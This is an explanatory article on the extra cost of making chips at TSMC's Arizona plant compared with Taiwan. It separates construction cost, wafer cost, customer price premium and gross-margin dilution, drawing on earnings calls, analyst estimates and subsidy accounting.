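Published figures for the extra cost of making chips in Arizona range from less than 10% to four or five times the cost in Taiwan. Much of the spread arises because the figures measure four different things. Construction cost is what TSMC spends on buildings and their supply systems. The cost premium is how much more TSMC spends to make a wafer in Arizona than to make the same wafer in Taiwan, and the price premium is how much more the customer pays for it. Gross-margin dilution is the number of percentage points by which plants outside Taiwan lower TSMC's company-wide gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs.

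### Buildings and machines

The highest figure, four to five times, applies only to construction. On TSMC's January 2023 earnings call, Randy Abrams, an analyst at Credit Suisse, asked why the American project looked so expensive. He estimated from TSMC's announcements that Arizona required about US$800 million of investment per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, against US$300 million at a large TSMC site in Taiwan. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, would not give a figure for the total gap. He said the main reason was the construction cost of buildings and facilities, which "can be 4 to 5x greater" in the United States, according to the call transcript, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*. He attributed the higher construction cost to labour, permits, safety rules, recent inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place.

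Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* records that another analyst took the multiple to cover all of TSMC's capital spending, and that TSMC's head of investor relations corrected him. The distinction matters because most of the money spent on a fab goes on machines, which cost roughly the same wherever the buyer installs them. If buildings account for US$20 of every US$100 spent on a fab in Taiwan, and they cost four to five times as much in Arizona while the machines cost the same, the total rises to between US$160 and US$180. The 20% share is an assumption, but the example shows how a fivefold difference in construction costs can leave the whole plant less than twice as expensive.

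Abrams's figures imply a larger gap, about 2.7 times. But he had to estimate the Taiwanese site's capacity himself, and TSMC had built much of the site before the inflation Huang mentioned.

### What a wafer costs TSMC

Morris Chang's 50% estimate is for the cost of chips, and he first made it about a different American plant. In April 2022 he said that chips from TSMC's older factory in the Portland, Oregon, area cost 50% more than those made in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. A few years of effort had improved the factory's performance but hardly changed the gap. That November, at a summit in Bangkok, he said that chips made in Arizona might cost at least 50% more, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC founder Chang says US welcomes chipmaker's Arizona plant plan*. Unlike most other commentators, Chang knew an American plant's costs over many years. But he had already retired, the Phoenix plant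 was two years from production, and the older factory used much less advanced technology. He also criticized the American policy as "a very expensive exercise in futility".

In TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson gives a much lower estimate. He concludes that processing the same wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. The figure comes from a commercial model that chip buyers use to challenge foundries' prices, which adds up costs by machine and process step. In this model, equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer. Labour makes up less than 2% because modern fabs are so automated, so the large difference in wages has little effect.

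Hutcheson's estimate is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement about construction. If American labour costs three times as much, it adds at most 4% to the cost of a wafer, which leaves about 6% for all other differences. If buildings cost four times as much, they would account for that whole 6% if they made up just 2% of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer. Chemicals such as sulphuric acid, which TSMC shipped from Taiwan, also cost more in Arizona. Both statements can be true only if buildings are a very small part of wafer cost or if something else, such as a subsidy, offsets the extra cost.

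Hutcheson also accepts that 50% extra is a reasonable rule of thumb for building the first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce, as TSMC did in Phoenix. His figure of less than 10% is therefore more plausible for a full, established plant than for the first fab in its early years.

### What customers pay

The best evidence on prices comes from a customer. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in Washington on 23 July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost AMD "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar parts from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She considered the expense worthwhile because it gave AMD a more diverse supply. Su expected the first Arizona chips by the end of that year, so she was probably describing agreed or expected prices. (Her timing is hard to square with reports that the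 plant was already making an AMD processor in January.)

Other customers may pay a different premium. 3dtested's *TSMC to charge premium for making chips outside of Taiwan* cites an earlier media report of a 20% to 30% premium for N5 and N4 chips made in Arizona. That report predates volume production at the plant, and Su's statement is stronger evidence because her company pays for the chips.

TSMC's policy is to charge more for wafers made outside Taiwan, though it does not publish its prices. On the January 2023 call, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled TSMC's managers saying in 2019 that prices would be the same everywhere, and asked what had changed. Huang replied that TSMC's prices reflect its value to customers, which now included a choice of manufacturing locations. C. C. Wei said more directly in October 2026 that prices vary with where the chips are made and the technology used, according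 to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

Su's range is consistent with Chang's 50%, because TSMC's production costs are well under half of its prices. Suppose a wafer sells for 100 in Taiwan and costs 40 to make, close to TSMC's average in mid-2025. Making it in Arizona for 50% more would cost 60. At a 20% price premium, the wafer would sell for 120 and TSMC would earn the same profit of 60, but its gross margin would fall from 60% to 50% because the price is higher. At a 10% premium, TSMC would recover only half of the extra cost.

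### How subsidies change the reported cost

The federal award to TSMC consists of US$6.6 billion in grants and up to US$5 billion in loans, and covers the three Arizona fabs planned at the time. TSMC can also claim a tax credit, which was 25% of qualifying investment when it built the first fab. At that rate, the credit would exceed the grants once qualifying investment across the site passed about US$26 billion.

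A subsidy for equipment can lower the reported cost of every wafer made with that equipment. A company spreads the price of a machine over its expected life as depreciation, which becomes part of the cost of each wafer. Under international accounting rules, the company may first subtract a grant from the recorded price. If a machine costs US$100 million and the government pays a quarter, the company can record it at US$75 million. Over five years, the annual depreciation is then US$15 million instead of US$20 million, although the machine's actual price has not changed.

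Estimates of the cost premium can therefore differ simply because only some include the subsidy. The loans have less effect on wafer costs. They may reduce the interest TSMC pays, but companies deduct ordinary interest after they calculate gross margin.

In January 2023, Huang said that government support, higher prices, lower costs and the advantages of large-scale production would let TSMC absorb the higher cost of its overseas fabs and keep its long-term gross margin at 53% or more.

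### The effect on TSMC's gross margin

Arizona first had a marked effect on TSMC's results in the second quarter of 2025, when the company's gross margin was 58.6%. In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Huang put the impact on the margin at "slightly more than 100 basis points" (just over 1 percentage point) and attributed it mainly to the Arizona fab. The stronger Taiwan dollar lowered the margin by about twice as much.

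TSMC has revised its forecasts since then:

| Date of statement | Gross-margin dilution from plants outside Taiwan |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 to 3 points a year from 2025, widening later to 3 to 4 |
| October 2025 | 1 to 2 points for 2025, with about 2 in the second half |
| July 2026 | 2 to 3 points a year in the early stages, then 3 to 4 |
| October 2026 | Close to 2 points for 2026, then 3 to 4 in the next few years |

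Dilution in 2025 was smaller than TSMC had first expected. Taiwan News reported the October 2025 revision and linked it to the company's scale. TSMC's total revenue was growing fast, so the costly plants had less effect on the average. 张's transcript of the October 2026 call gives the same reason for the 2026 figure, along with cost savings.

All of these forecasts cover more than the first fab. They include the plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which also began volume production in late 2024, and the rise to 3 or 4 points reflects further American fabs that have not opened yet. Even a precise figure for 2028 would therefore be little help in estimating the cost of N4 wafers in Phoenix.

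New processes also dilute TSMC's gross margin at first, wherever the company introduces them. In April 2026, TSMC (2026) forecast that its 2-nanometre process would take 2 to 3 points off its gross margin that year, almost the same range as for the overseas plants. By July it expected 3 to 4 points in the second half, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This dilution is unrelated to Arizona, where the first fab does not use the 2-nanometre process.

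The company's margin has risen despite both. It reached 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Dilution is the difference between the actual margin and what it would otherwise have been, so it can grow while the margin rises.

### What one point of dilution implies

With the plant's share of revenue, the dilution gives a rough idea of its margin. The relation is:

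dilution = revenue share × margin gap

The margin gap is TSMC's gross margin on its other business minus its gross margin in Arizona. The Arizona subsidiary brought in about 2% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report that relies on the technology site Wccftech. If Arizona caused the whole 1-point dilution, the gap was 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 points.

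Without Arizona, TSMC's margin would have been about 59.6%, so the margin in Arizona would have been about 10%. Production would have cost about 90 cents per dollar of sales in Arizona and 40 cents elsewhere. At equal prices, an Arizona wafer would have cost more than twice as much to make. If customers paid 10% more for Arizona wafers, the cost would have been about two and a half times Taiwan's.

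The inputs are too rough for an exact answer. The 2% share could be rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%, which would put the gap between 67 and 40 points. Huang also said only that the dilution was "mainly" from Arizona. Still, rounding alone does not bring the result close to TechInsights' figure of less than 10%.

The timing explains much more, because the fab was still increasing its output in the second quarter of 2025 and its machines cost the same whether or not they are busy. If machines account for two-thirds of the cost of a wafer in a full plant, running the plant half full doubles the machine cost per wafer and raises the total by about two-thirds, whether the plant is in Arizona or Taiwan.

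Depreciation also widens the gap. TSMC generally spreads the cost of its machines over about five years, and it began making 5-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2020. By mid-2025, the oldest machines on those lines had little or no depreciation left to charge, while the machines in Phoenix were new. In the extreme case, where the machines in Taiwan are fully written off, a wafer from an identical new plant would appear to cost three times as much. This difference shrinks as the Arizona machines age.

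The formula also compares Arizona with the average of everything else TSMC sells, old chips and new, rather than with N4 wafers made in Taiwan. The subsidiary's revenue may also depend on prices set inside the group. If the parent company buys the subsidiary's wafers and resells them for more, the subsidiary's accounts understate what customers paid. For example, if Arizona wafers actually brought in 4% of the group's revenue, the margin gap would be 25 points, and the cost at equal prices would be about 1.6 times the average elsewhere. The "more than twice" estimate therefore describes one start-up quarter under several assumptions, and is a poor guide to the lasting cost premium.

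### Why the subsidiary can make a profit

The subsidiary's own results have been much better than one would expect from a 10% margin. According to 何, it made losses until 2024 and its first quarterly profit in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, it contributed about 1% of TSMC's profit, or roughly NT$4 billion (US$130 million). Its profit fell in the third quarter but later recovered, and in the first quarter of 2026 it provided more than 3% of both the group's revenue and its profit. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue passed NT$40 billion, but its profit fell to just under NT$19 billion.

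The failure at Linde's gas plant in 2025 may have contributed to that year's fall in third-quarter profit, but Patel and colleagues said only that the scrapped wafers were worth millions of dollars. A loss of a few million would be small beside a quarterly profit of about US$130 million, although lost production time would add to it. Huang had warned in July that the overseas plants would reduce margins more in the third quarter as they increased production, so some decline was likely even without the gas failure.

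A plant can make money and still lower the company's overall margin. If TSMC earns a gross margin of 60% elsewhere and 40% in Arizona, the Arizona plant is profitable, but its sales pull the company's average below 60%. The plant still adds to TSMC's total profit in dollars, unless it takes orders that a Taiwanese plant could have filled more cheaply.

The 2026 results suggest that the gap has narrowed. The plant's profit of almost NT$19 billion was about 47% of its revenue of just over NT$40 billion. If that profit came from making chips, the plant's gross margin would have been at least 47%, since net profit is calculated after further expenses and tax. TSMC's overall gross margin was 67.7%, so the gap would have been at most about 21 points. Arizona made up about 3% of revenue, so it would have lowered the group's margin by at most 0.7 points. At equal prices, its production cost would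 have been at most about 1.7 times the average at TSMC's other plants, down from more than double a year earlier.

This calculation also has a weakness, because the subsidiary's profit may include money that did not come from making chips. Companies can record some grants as income, and tax benefits can raise net profit without changing gross margin. The prices TSMC's companies charge each other could also shift profit between Taiwan and Arizona. These shifts cancel out in TSMC's consolidated accounts, so they change the subsidiary's reported profit but not the group's gross margin.
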